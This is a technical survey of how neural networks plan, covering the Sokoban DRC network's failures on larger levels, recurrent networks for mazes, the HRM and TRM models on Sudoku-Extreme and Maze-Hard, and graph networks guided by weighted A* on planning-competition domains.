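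Some of the decline in the table could come from the replacement readout rather than level size. The readout agrees with the original output layers on only 77.9% of moves in validation levels. Most disagreements must be harmless, because if each one were fatal, the network would complete a 50-move solution about four times in a million. Often two moves are equally good, or the player can walk back. But a few wrong moves push a box into a dead end, and longer solutions offer more chances for that. If the readout made a fatal error on one move in 200, it would ruin 22% of 50-move solutions and 63% of 200-move solutions, even with a perfect plan in memory.

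A good control would be to pad the small levels with walls to ten by ten, run the original output layers on them, and compare the results. Until this is done, the figures are best treated as a rough lower bound on what the planning layers can do.

The levels also differ in difficulty. The network solved none of the 40 levels in the Nabokosmos collection, although none is larger than ten squares in both dimensions. In Sokoban Jr. 1, an easier collection, it solved 14 of the 19 levels above that size. It still did worse on larger levels within the same collection, solving 74% of those 19 levels compared with 90% of the others in Sokoban Jr. 1. In Simple Sokoban, it solved 24 of the 51 larger levels and all ten smaller ones. These comparisons hold the style of level roughly constant, so they are better evidence than the overall table that size lowers the solve rate, but they still cannot separate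 the effect of size on the planner from its effect on the readout.

### Two boxes, one target

The network sometimes fails even on small boards that need only short plans. In one small level, it endlessly tries to push two boxes onto the same target. This is consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that the network builds a path for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole future board. Competition between arrows settles conflicts on a shared square and usually leads the boxes to different targets. When two paths still lead to the same target, nothing in the known mechanism checks whether the paths together solve the level.

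### The zig-zag test

The network fails most clearly on a level that anyone can solve. The boxes start on the left, the targets are on the right, and a single corridor between them winds up and down through a series of vertical lanes. The level has no tempting shortcuts and requires few decisions. The researchers can make it as large as they like by adding and lengthening lanes.

With the replacement readout, the network solves these levels up to 15 by 15 squares, a size with five lanes. At 16 by 16 and above, it fails every time, regardless of thinking time. It pushes the boxes through some of the lanes but never finds the complete route.

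Distance is the most obvious possible explanation. With three-by-three kernels, a path can grow by at most one square per layer, so the nine layers of DRC(3,3) can extend it by at most nine squares per move. Averages and maximums taken over the whole board spread information faster, but they don't preserve positions and so cannot transmit a route.

A 16-by-16 level has 14 × 14 = 196 squares inside its outer wall. At nine squares per step, even a path through all of them would take only about 22 steps of computation. The real network is slower. On a 20-by-20 level, its paths grew by seven to ten squares in the first four steps, or roughly two squares per step. At the slowest rate, 196 squares would take 112 steps. The researchers gave the network up to 128 thinking steps on the human-made levels. Walls take up part of the space, so the real corridor is much shorter than 196 squares. Paths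 also grow from both ends at once.

Thinking steps do not move the limit beyond 15 by 15, so a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

### Paths that fade

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's activations on a level with a long detour, the same design that showed how the network backs out of a dead end. The network solves the level at 20 by 20 squares but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. It fails on the largest version because the values in the path channels shrink as the path gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too small to extend the path.

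A toy calculation shows why extra computation does not help. Suppose the value of each new square on a path is 0.85 times that of the square before it. The value falls to 0.44 of its starting level five squares from the box and to 0.09 after 15 squares. Further rounds of computation reproduce the same values, because each square's value is still 0.85 times its neighbour's. The signal reaches distant squares but is too weak there to outweigh anything else. This rarely matters on training boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart.

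If fading is the cause, stronger weights should help. The researchers multiplied the kernels through which the memory updates itself, including the plan extension kernels, by 1.2. In the toy version, this raises the factor from 0.85 to 1.02, so the path no longer fades. The real network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 squares and the detour level up to 40 by 40, with no retraining and the same replacement readout. Since the readout worked on these larger boards, it was not what had stopped the network at 16 by 16.

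The paper is inconsistent about the 40-by-40 level. The main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, with activations elsewhere changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed and probably right. The toy version behaves similarly. A factor of 1.4 raises 0.85 to 1.19, so every path, including the wrong ones, grows stronger with length, and the negative values that normally clear a blocked path no longer can.

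Fading only partly explains the results of the zig-zag test. A corridor with five lanes is longer than 15 squares, yet the network gets through it, presumably because it can start pushing with a partial plan and extend the plan as it goes. It is unclear why this stops working between 15 and 16 squares, especially as the larger levels have both more lanes and longer ones. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well than scaling all the memory kernels, so something outside those channels must contribute.

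Even with this repair, the paths fade again on much larger levels, and raising the factor further risks the loops seen at 1.4. No single kernel strength seems to suit every level size, and training on ten-by-ten boards never penalised the network for having kernels too weak for longer paths.

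## Recurrent networks that solve larger mazes and harder Sudokus by running longer

Larger mazes take longer to solve, so a network should be able to run longer on them. The Sokoban network improved a little with extra thinking steps, but its builders did not prepare it to run for hundreds of them. Since 2021, several groups have built networks that can run this long, trained them on small mazes and then run them for many more steps on large ones. The best of these networks went from nine-by-nine mazes to 99-by-99 mazes without losing accuracy, but they failed on nine-by-nine mazes that contained a loop.

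Each network receives a picture of a maze and marks every square of the route at once, so it outputs a complete plan and takes no actions. The networks learn by imitation, from mazes with the shortest path already drawn in.

### One block of weights, many rounds

An ordinary deep network has separate weights in every layer, so nobody can make it deeper after training. A recurrent network applies one block of weights again and again. For a maze *x* and *m* rounds, its output is

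*f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))*

Here *p* turns the picture into a list of numbers for each pixel, *r* is the repeated block, and *h* turns the final numbers into a yes or no for each pixel. Nothing in *r* depends on *m* or on the size of the picture, so a tester can raise *m* for a larger maze. Larger mazes need more rounds because information travels only a few pixels per round.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of nine by nine pixels and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13. An answer counted only if every pixel was right. Networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 rounds and more than 70% when run for 25. At an equal depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, compared with 22.5% for ordinary networks.

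The researchers took each answer from the round in which the network was most confident. This partly hid a problem that appears when such networks run for much longer.

### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that these older networks deteriorated when they ran far past the number of rounds used in training. The networks could reach a correct answer and then lose it, a problem the researchers called *overthinking*. The older networks solved none of the 59-by-59-pixel mazes.

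In that design, the network receives the maze only at the start. After that, its only record of the walls is in numbers that the block rewrites every round, so small errors can build up. In a hypothetical case where each round preserved 99% of the information about the maze, 74% would remain after 30 rounds and almost none after 1,000.

The first remedy, which the researchers call *recall*, is to feed the original picture into the block at every round. The other changes the training. The researchers run the network for a random number of rounds, treat the result as a new starting point, and run it for a further random number, never more than 30 in total. They then adjust the weights only for what happened in the later rounds. The network gets practice at improving half-finished or damaged answers, and it can't easily learn a behaviour that works only in, say, round five. The training objective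 combines this error with the ordinary error after a full 30 rounds:

*L = (1 − α) · L₃₀ + α · L_progressive*

For mazes, the best α was only 0.01, yet even this small weight made a clear difference on the larger ones.

| Network trained on 9×9 mazes | Solved at 13×13 | Solved at 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no repetition | 38.2% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 85.6% | 0% |
| Repeated block, new training | 86.1% | 0% |
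| Repeated block, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Repeated block, recall and new training | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The best networks needed about 980 rounds for the 59-by-59 mazes, more than 30 times the maximum in training. These averages leave out training runs that scored below 99% on the training mazes, which excluded one in five of the maze networks with recall.

The network solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. The paper also shows one solved maze of 801 by 801. The main text gives 20,000 rounds for this maze and a caption gives 10,000. The stated number of layers fits 20,000.

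Recall also lets a network recover from interference. After 50 rounds on one maze, the researchers replaced each network's internal state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in 97% to 100% of cases, while networks without recall never did.

A retest in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) supports the claim that overthinking is gone, at least on small mazes. The network that Bansal and colleagues released solved all 32 nine-by-nine test mazes by round 25 and kept them solved through round 120. But when the researchers froze each pixel once its answer had settled, the network solved none. The settled pixels were probably still passing on information that others needed.

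Extra rounds helped much less on problems that were harder but not larger. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a chess collection. The best design solved 94.2% of unseen puzzles of the same difficulty and 82.7% of the next 100,000 in order of difficulty. On much harder puzzles, performance appeared to reach a ceiling that neither remedy removed.

### Mazes with loops

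Every maze in these experiments had exactly one route between any two points and a start at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed these features but kept the same networks.

They first confirmed the results on maze size. DT-Net, the network from Bansal and colleagues, solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99 by 99 when run for 3,000 rounds. PI-Net, another group's network that searches for a stable internal state, did nearly as well up to 59 by 59.

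When the start had more than one opening, DT-Net's accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's to 94%. Both did worse as the number of openings increased. Running more rounds did not help, and the failure rate was roughly the same on large and small mazes.

Loops in the maze reduced accuracy more. Removing walls at random creates loops, which provide alternative routes, and accuracy fell steeply as the share of missing walls rose. Running DT-Net for more than 30 rounds did not change the results.

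The wrong answers suggest that DT-Net had learned something like *dead-end filling*, a simple method for solving mazes. The method blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and goal, and repeats until no such square is left. Suppose a corridor runs from the start through squares B and C to the goal, with a side branch from B to D to E. E has one open neighbour, so the method fills it. D is now a dead end too, and filling it leaves only the correct route. Longer branches take more rounds, so this method would need more time on larger mazes.

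If there is also an opening between E and C, then D and E each have two open neighbours, so the method fills nothing and returns both the direct route and the detour. DT-Net makes the same mistake and leaves loops in its answer. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

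DT-Net does not match dead-end filling in every case. Dead-end filling can solve mazes whose start has several ways out, because it fills the useless branches as usual, but DT-Net failed on 28% of small mazes of this kind. It had learned a similar method, but one that also depended on a quirk of the training mazes.

On those training mazes, filling dead ends and finding the shortest path always give the same picture, so training could not favour either. Knutson and colleagues suggest this may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level. The comparison seems fair for mazes with loops, where the network competently carries out the wrong task. It fits the start-placement failures less well, since the researchers found no pattern in those errors.

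They also retrained the networks on nine-by-nine mazes with some loops. Opening just 1% of the walls sharply raised accuracy across the whole range of tests. However, networks trained on mazes with more loops did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify a method behind their answers.

Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two internal states while its answer stayed correct, whereas Bansal and colleagues had thought that their networks settled into a fixed state. A program that waited for the state to stop changing before stopping the network would therefore usually run forever.

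### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The same basic idea drew much wider attention in 2025, when small recurrent networks solved puzzles on which large language models scored zero. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 27-million-parameter network, usually called HRM, and tested it on two new sets of puzzles.

*Sudoku-Extreme* contains nine-by-nine Sudokus on which a fast conventional solver backtracks an average of 22 times, compared with 0.45 times for another recent collection. Solving a Sudoku doesn't require finding a sequence of actions, so it tests search more than planning proper. *Maze-Hard* contains 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. HRM was trained separately on 1,000 puzzles of each kind.

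The network has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. The fast module keeps a state *z_L* and the slow one a state *z_H*. For a puzzle *x*, one pass goes as follows.

1. The fast module updates *z_L* twice, using *z_L*, *z_H* and *x*.
2. The slow module updates *z_H* once, using *z_L* and *z_H*.
3. Both steps happen a second time.
4. An output layer reads a complete answer from *z_H*.

The network then keeps both states and starts another pass, up to 16 in all. Training compares the answer with the solution and adjusts the weights after every pass, a method called *deep supervision*. A separate output learns to predict whether the answer is already correct, so that training can move on to another puzzle. In testing, HRM runs all 16 passes, which amounts to 384 layers.

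HRM's intermediate answers give some idea of how it works. On mazes, it appeared to mark several possible paths, remove the blocked ones and then refine the rest. On Sudokus, it filled in digits and later undid some of them. Wang and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They did not alter the states to see whether the answers changed as expected, so the evidence is much weaker than for the Sokoban network.

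### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that most of this design was unnecessary. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single network with two layers. It stores the puzzle *x*, a current answer *y* and a working memory *z*:

*z ← net(x, y, z)*, six times

*y ← net(y, z)*, once

TRM repeats this cycle three times per pass and makes up to 16 passes. Each cycle has seven updates and each update applies two layers, so TRM applies 42 layers per pass and up to 672 in total.

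| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high | Undisclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer without repetition | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (maze) | 87.4% | 0% |

The last two rows differ in how information moves between squares. One version uses attention, which computes during each run which squares should exchange information. The other has fixed weights for every pair of positions. This suits a Sudoku grid, but that version failed completely on mazes. No version had the best score on both Sudokus and mazes.

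The largest gain came from a change in training. HRM traces errors back through only the final update of each module, assuming that the states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the states had not settled, and traced errors through a whole cycle instead. Without this change, TRM scored 56.5% on Sudoku-Extreme, about the same as HRM. With the change in place, using four layers instead of two, and fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, lowered the score to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

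The headline score may have been slightly high, as *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of 83.6% for TRM over three training runs.

### Augmentation and puzzle identifiers

Researchers made new versions of the 1,000 Sudoku training puzzles by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that preserve the rules. TRM had 1,000 such versions of each puzzle, so it could train on up to a million grids. There were still only 1,000 underlying puzzles, but the researchers had supplied the knowledge that digits are interchangeable. The 1,000 figure needs much less qualification for mazes, where TRM used eight rotations and reflections and HRM used none.

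HRM's near-perfect Sudoku results came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, the score was 55%, although the paper's abstract also describes "nearly perfect performance" in connection with 1,000 examples. The larger set is still useful for comparison, because a transformer without repetition reached only 16.9% on it.

The most thorough check of HRM's parts used another benchmark, ARC-AGI. Each ARC task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. HRM's reported score on the public tasks of the first edition was 41%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden tasks and describes experiments that removed or replaced parts of the system.

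Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which feeds each answer back in for another pass, had a much larger effect. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one during testing still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

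ARC Prize also found that HRM is seriously restricted because it cannot attempt a task without training on it first. When HRM is given a new grid, it receives an identifier for the task instead of the task's example pairs. It learns what each identifier means during training, by practising on that task's examples. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that TRM also depends completely on these identifiers. It solved 40% of tasks with the correct identifiers and none with random or blank ones.

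Their other results raise doubts about whether running longer matters on ARC. TRM scored 38.25% after the first of its four rounds and 40.5% after the last, and further rounds added nothing. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each task helped more, raising the score from 29.25% to 40%.

These findings do not transfer directly to Sudoku and mazes, where puzzles have no individual identifiers and extra rounds do help. Wang and colleagues found that an HRM trained with at most eight passes solved more Sudokus when allowed 16. In *Random Recursive Models* (2026), a similar network trained with 16 applications of its layers improved on Maze-Hard when given 24. ARC solutions usually need only a few transformations, whereas a hard Sudoku involves long chains of deduction.

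### Puzzles unlike those in training

Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard test models on new puzzles of the same size and kind as the training puzzles. Work from 2026 tested HRM and TRM on puzzles that differ more from the training puzzles, and both did poorly.

Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, trained networks on nine-by-nine Sudokus and tested them on other sizes. HRM and TRM solved none of the much easier four-by-four puzzles. They couldn't take larger grids as input, because they learn a separate list of numbers for each digit and have none for the new symbols in a 16-by-16 puzzle. The paper's own design treats all symbols alike, so swapping two digits in a puzzle always swaps them in the answer. It can therefore accept new symbols after training, and Freinschlag and colleagues report that it generalises to four-by-four, 16-by-16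 and 25-by-25 puzzles.

HRM can also fail on nine-by-nine puzzles that are too easy. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), it may correctly fill the single empty square of an almost complete Sudoku in an early pass and then lose the answer in a later one. This is overthinking again, and since HRM receives the puzzle in every pass, recall alone is evidently not enough to prevent it. The training set contained only extremely hard puzzles, so a nearly finished grid, though very easy, was a rare instance for HRM in the sense used earlier.

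Results have been better on larger mazes, for designs that do not depend on grid size. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a network with only 32,000 parameters, trained on 30-by-30 mazes. Given 2,048 steps, it solved 81% of mazes at 90 by 90 and 47% at 120 by 120. It did much worse when stopping was automatic, so anyone running it on a new maze size would have to set a generous number of steps in advance.

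Extra steps may help only up to a point. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a network with a repeated block on graph problems, and proves that it can solve every test graph up to a difficulty limit that depends on how hard the training problems were and how many rounds training used. Extra rounds help within this limit and may do harm beyond it. The theorem concerns a simplified setting, but it fits the decline between 90 and 120.

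### Where large language models now stand

The language models' scores of zero in 2025 came from an uneven comparison, because HRM and TRM were trained on the kind of puzzle in the test, while the language models received only a prompt. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 still solved none of the 200 puzzles they were given from each set.

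Some of these models could still solve mazes. On a separate set of 100 mazes shown as images, *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports scores of 91% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and 96% for GPT-5.5. Claude models of the same generation scored between 2% and 6%. GPT-5.5 scored only 15% when it answered without reasoning first, so these models also depend heavily on extra computation.

By October 2026, the scores of zero were out of date. The same team tested newer models on the first 50 puzzles of each set and counted their failures. On Sudoku-Extreme, GPT-6 Astra returned no answer for six puzzles and broke the rules in four, so it solved at most 40. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at most 33, partly because it ran out of its token allowance on 14, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most 27. The true scores are probably only a little lower, since *Lattice Deduction Transformers* mentions just a few other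 wrong answers. On Maze-Hard, each model found a valid but unnecessarily long path in 14 to 21 mazes, so none solved more than 36 of the 50.

The small networks therefore still lead on both sets, though by less than before. TRM's 87.4% on Sudoku is within sampling error of the highest score GPT-6 Astra could have got on 50 puzzles. More recent specialised networks do better. One in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) solves 93.9% of the Sudokus, but only 73.0% of the mazes. On ARC-AGI, large models are well ahead. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on the first edition and 31.1% on the second, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for TRM.

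Repetition can also help a language model. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to improve a partial solution repeatedly. It solved 64.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 91.1% of Maze-Hard, beating TRM on the mazes. The same model trained to answer in one go solved 0.5% of the Sudokus and none of the mazes.

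## Graph networks that learn policies for whole families of planning problems

The Sudoku networks in the previous section could not accept a larger grid because they store a separate list of numbers for each digit. Networks for classical planning avoid this by attaching their weights to kinds of relation, such as one block resting on another, so the same weights apply to any number of blocks. One such network, trained on problems with at most 29 blocks, solved every test problem without search, including one with 488 blocks. The same training method solved only 24% of problems about planetary rovers, for reasons that are partly understood.

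### Blocksworld in a formal language

In classical planning, the starting state is fully known and every action has a predictable effect. Researchers usually describe such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which separates a domain from its instances. The domain lists *predicates* (the properties and relations that objects can have) and *action schemas* (templates for actions). An instance adds the objects, a starting state and a goal.

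In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The predicates are on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x), which means that nothing is on top of x, and holding(x). Filling in a predicate with objects gives an *atom*, and a state is the set of atoms that are true. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, use a tower of three blocks as their example:

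*on(b3, b2), on(b2, b1), ontable(b1), clear(b3)*

A possible goal is on(b1, b2), which puts the bottom block on the middle one.

One of the four action schemas is unstack(x, y). It requires that x is clear and on y, and that the arm is empty. Afterwards the arm holds x, and y is clear. The other three are for picking up a block from the table, putting a held block on the table, and stacking a held block on another block. The shortest plan for the example has six actions: unstack b3 and put it down, unstack b2 and put it down, then pick up b1 and stack it on b2.

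A problem with 488 blocks uses the same predicates and schemas. A simple policy, which Geffner and Bonet describe in words, solves every instance by moving all blocks to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice and each move takes two actions, so the policy needs at most 1,952 actions for 488 blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a general policy doesn't have to find it.

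### A network for any number of objects

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot take in a problem with more blocks than it was built for. Action Schema Networks (*ASNets*; Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2020) were an early solution. They have one small module for every possible atom and one for every possible action, linked wherever an atom appears in an action's requirements or effects. All actions from the same schema share weights, so a network can be trained on a handful of small problems, by imitating a conventional planner, and the same weights can be used on much larger ones. The drawback is that the network becomes very large on big problems. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible atoms for "on" alone, and each needs a module.

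Relational graph networks, such as the one Aichmüller and colleagues use, store numbers for each object and compute messages only for atoms that are true or part of the goal.

1. Each object starts with a list of 32 zeros.
2. Each atom sends a message to each of its objects, computed from their current lists by a function that belongs to the predicate. The order matters, so on(b3, b2) sends different messages to b3 and b2.
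3. Each object combines its incoming messages with a smooth version of the maximum, and a shared function updates its list.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of layers.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) describes how such a network can score actions. Goal atoms get separate predicates, so that "b1 is on b2" and "b1 should be on b2" produce different messages. Each currently possible action becomes an object linked to the objects it involves. After the last layer, an output function takes the action's list and a summary of the others and produces the action value *Q*, an estimate of how many steps it will take to reach the goal if this action comes first.

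A graph network handles a larger instance by passing more messages with the same weights, and renaming the blocks has no effect. By contrast, a transformer that writes plans as text may have a maximum number of objects built into its vocabulary. However, graph networks have a fixed list of predicates. Aichmüller and colleagues had to leave out five levels of one puzzle benchmark because they used a predicate that never appeared in training.

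### Search that trains its own guide

A network learning from rewards gets no useful signal until it reaches a goal, and random actions rarely build the required towers. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse by following one path at a time. When the rules are known, a search program can instead return to any earlier state and try a different action. Aichmüller and colleagues' method, Generalized Search for Planning (GSP), uses the network to guide such a search and then trains the network on what the search finds.

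The search program is weighted A*. It keeps a queue of possible actions in the states it has reached, and scores action *a* in state *s* as

*f(s, a) = g(s) + w · Q(s, a)*

Each step counts as −1, so *g* is minus the number of steps taken so far, and *Q* is the network's estimate of minus the number remaining. The program always tries the action with the highest score. The researchers set *w* to 2, which favours actions that seem close to the goal over those found early.

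In the three-block example, the arm must first unstack b3. It can then put b3 on the table, which leaves five actions including this one, or put it back on b2, which leaves seven. If the network's values are correct, the scores are −1 + 2 × (−5) = −11 and −1 + 2 × (−7) = −15, so the program puts b3 on the table.

After a search, the network trains towards a target *y* for each action. For actions on the path to the goal, the target is

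*y = max{ R, −1 + max Q(s′, a′) }*

The second term is the usual Q-learning target, one step plus the best estimated value in the next state *s′*. *R* is minus the number of steps the solution took from this point. Since the best plan cannot be longer than one already found, *R* is a lower bound on the correct value.

Suppose an early version of the network gives unstacking b3 a value of −9 and the best action after it a value of −8. Ordinary Q-learning would set the target at −1 − 8 = −9 and change nothing. But the search has found the six-step plan, so *R* and the target are both −6. The squared error is 9, and training raises the estimate. The bound corrects only values that are too low. If the network had given the next action −3, the target would be −4, even though no plan is that short. Training corrects such overestimates only as accurate values spread back from the goal.

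Only the second term applies to actions off the solution path. An action that leads to a state with no available actions gets a fixed penalty, but this doesn't cover every dead end. A Sokoban player who has pushed a box into a corner can still walk around, so the network has to learn from other updates that the level is lost.

The program also chooses which training instance to try next. It favours instances it has solved after exploring more states than the plan needed, since the guidance there is useful but still imperfect. Its second choice is instances where the search went straight to a goal, and its last is those it has never solved.

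Averaged over five training runs, removing the bound *R* cut coverage in the Spanner domain from 97% to 36%. Removing other parts had mixed effects. Without the preference among instances, coverage fell from 83% to 63% in Blocksworld but rose from 19% to 33% in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles. *REAP* (2026) applies the same combination of graph network, weighted A* and Q-learning to robots that rearrange objects.

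### The 2023 competition benchmark

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition has ten domains, each with 100 small instances for training and validation and 90 test instances, many far larger. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a separate network for each domain for 12 hours. They tested each network both by following its output greedily and by using it to guide weighted A*, with a limit of 10,000 explored actions or one hour per instance.

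They compared GSP with four other planners. Lifted HER, from Ståhlberg and Geffner, uses the same kind of network but explores one path at a time and learns from its failures. For example, if the goal was to stack a on b on c but the arm stacked d on e on f, the method treats this as a success at a different goal of the same shape. Larger goals become reachable as training continues. "WL features" counts patterns in the state, similar to those a graph network can compute, and uses a simpler statistical model to learn a heuristic from solved examples. LAMA is a classical planner that works in any domain without learning. The fourth planner is a baseline in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, and combines GSP's network with Monte Carlo tree search during training.

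| Domain | GSP, greedy | GSP, with search | Lifted HER | WL features | LAMA | AlphaZero-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 98% | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Miconic (lift passengers) | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 28% |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 100% | 27% | 97% | 71% | 33% | 73% |
| Ferry (moving cars) | 87% | 77% | 100% | 73% | 78% | 19% |
| Transport (deliveries) | 73% | 57% | 96% | 56% | 77% | 0% |
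| Satellite (taking images) | 61% | 33% | 56% | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 41% | 29% | 40% | 52% | 40% | 0% |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 24% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 79% | 0% |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 20% | 28% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 8% | 37% | 44% | 0% |
| Average | 62% | 47% | 62% | 57% | 63% | 15% |

On average, greedy GSP, Lifted HER and LAMA are within one percentage point of each other, so the results don't show that GSP is the best planner. Distincter, a learned heuristic from another group that skips symmetrical states and actions, averages slightly more, at 66%. The methods are uneven across domains. LAMA solves every Satellite problem but only a third of the Spanner problems, while greedy GSP does best where a simple policy exists.

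The 100% coverage in Blocksworld comes from the one training run out of five that scored best on the validation instances. Average coverage over the five runs was 83%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so someone repeating the training once might get a much weaker policy. Choosing a network by its validation score is also unreliable. In Transport, the chosen network solved 73% of the test instances, below the five-run average of 85%. Validation instances are small, and a network that does well on them may still fail on large ones.

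Lifted HER and GSP use almost the same network, so they differ mainly in how they explore. Lifted HER's relabelling works well when a goal consists of separate parts, such as several deliveries, and poorly when partial success is rare or useless, as in Floortile. On Lifted HER's own benchmark, GSP solved 93% of the problems in the Delivery domain, compared with 12% for Lifted HER, which rarely delivered two boxes during training. The comparison favours GSP somewhat, because its developers used some test instances to choose among saved versions of the network.

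The AlphaZero-style baseline did badly nearly everywhere. Aichmüller and colleagues think that tree search from the current state is a poor way to find distant goals, but they acknowledge that more simulations or a better implementation might help.

LAMA's scores reflect years of engineering as well as its heuristics. To separate the two, the researchers put a classical heuristic called FF, which estimates distance by pretending that actions never undo anything, into their own search program. FF solved 12% of Blocksworld instances, compared with 79% for the learned heuristic. In Satellite, however, FF solved 67% and the learned heuristic 33%.

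### Puzzles of a fixed size

The benchmark version of Sokoban grows from 11 by 11 squares and three boxes in training to 99 by 99 squares and 79 boxes in the test. Aichmüller and colleagues also trained a network on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes and tested it on levels of the same size. Acting greedily, it solved 681 of 1,000 levels, more than twice Lifted HER's 309, and with search it solved all 1,000. The DRC from the earlier sections solves about 99% of ordinary levels of this size without search, but it trained on far more levels and was designed for boards.

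GSP's search examined 207 possibilities per level on average, compared with 3,298 for an earlier system using weighted A*. About a quarter of that gap arises because the earlier system examined 32 possibilities at once. When GSP did the same, it examined 972, still less than a third of the earlier system's number. But it was slower, taking 61 seconds per level compared with 23, because its graph network takes longer to run than the earlier system's simpler network.

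GSP solved none of the five-by-five sliding-tile puzzles. Even the training puzzles were hard, and an untrained network gives a search no useful guidance, so GSP never found a solution to learn from. Two earlier systems solved all 1,000 test puzzles. They gave the search a larger budget after each failure and used faster networks.

PushWorld is a harder variant of Sokoban in which objects have irregular shapes and can push one another. People solve most of its levels fairly easily, according to *On Limits of GNNs for Planning in Pushworld* (Hesse, 2025). After training on simple computer-generated levels, GSP solved 93 of 200 new ones greedily and all 200 with search. On hand-designed levels from the next stage of difficulty, the greedy policy solved only five, but search solved 48 of the 63 it could attempt. LAMA solved 60 hand-designed levels. It explored about 30 times as many states as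 GSP but took 41 seconds on average, compared with GSP's 576.

### Good choices nearby, poor estimates far away

Search always helped in these puzzles, but it often hurt performance on the competition benchmark, where it cut coverage from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld and from 100% to 27% in Spanner.

A greedy policy only compares actions available in the same state, which GSP's network scores together in one graph. Weighted A* compares actions from different states, so it also needs their values to be right relative to each other across the whole problem. Aichmüller and colleagues found that, as problems get larger, the network's ability to compare actions across states deteriorates faster than its ability to compare actions within a state.

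An invented example shows how a network can work well as a greedy policy but guide a search badly. Suppose the longest training plans took about 100 steps, the test problem needs 400, and the network's values level off at −100. In each state, the network still values the good action at −100 and the bad one at −100.6, so a greedy policy picks the good action every time and reaches the goal. Weighted A* scores the bad first action at 2 × (−100.6) = −201.2. After two good steps, it scores the next good action at −2 + 2 × (−100) = −202, which is lower, so it goes back and tries the bad first action. It keeps returning to old alternatives in this way until it reaches its search limit.

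Hesse observed this kind of levelling off in a much simpler task, moving to a goal on an empty grid. A network trained on grids up to 9 by 9 solved only 41% of those between 10 by 10 and 19 by 19. It estimated the value of a state from the sum of all the objects' lists. This sum grew with the grid until the output function received numbers unlike any in training. On a 17-by-17 grid, the network predicted more than five remaining steps when the goal had already been reached.

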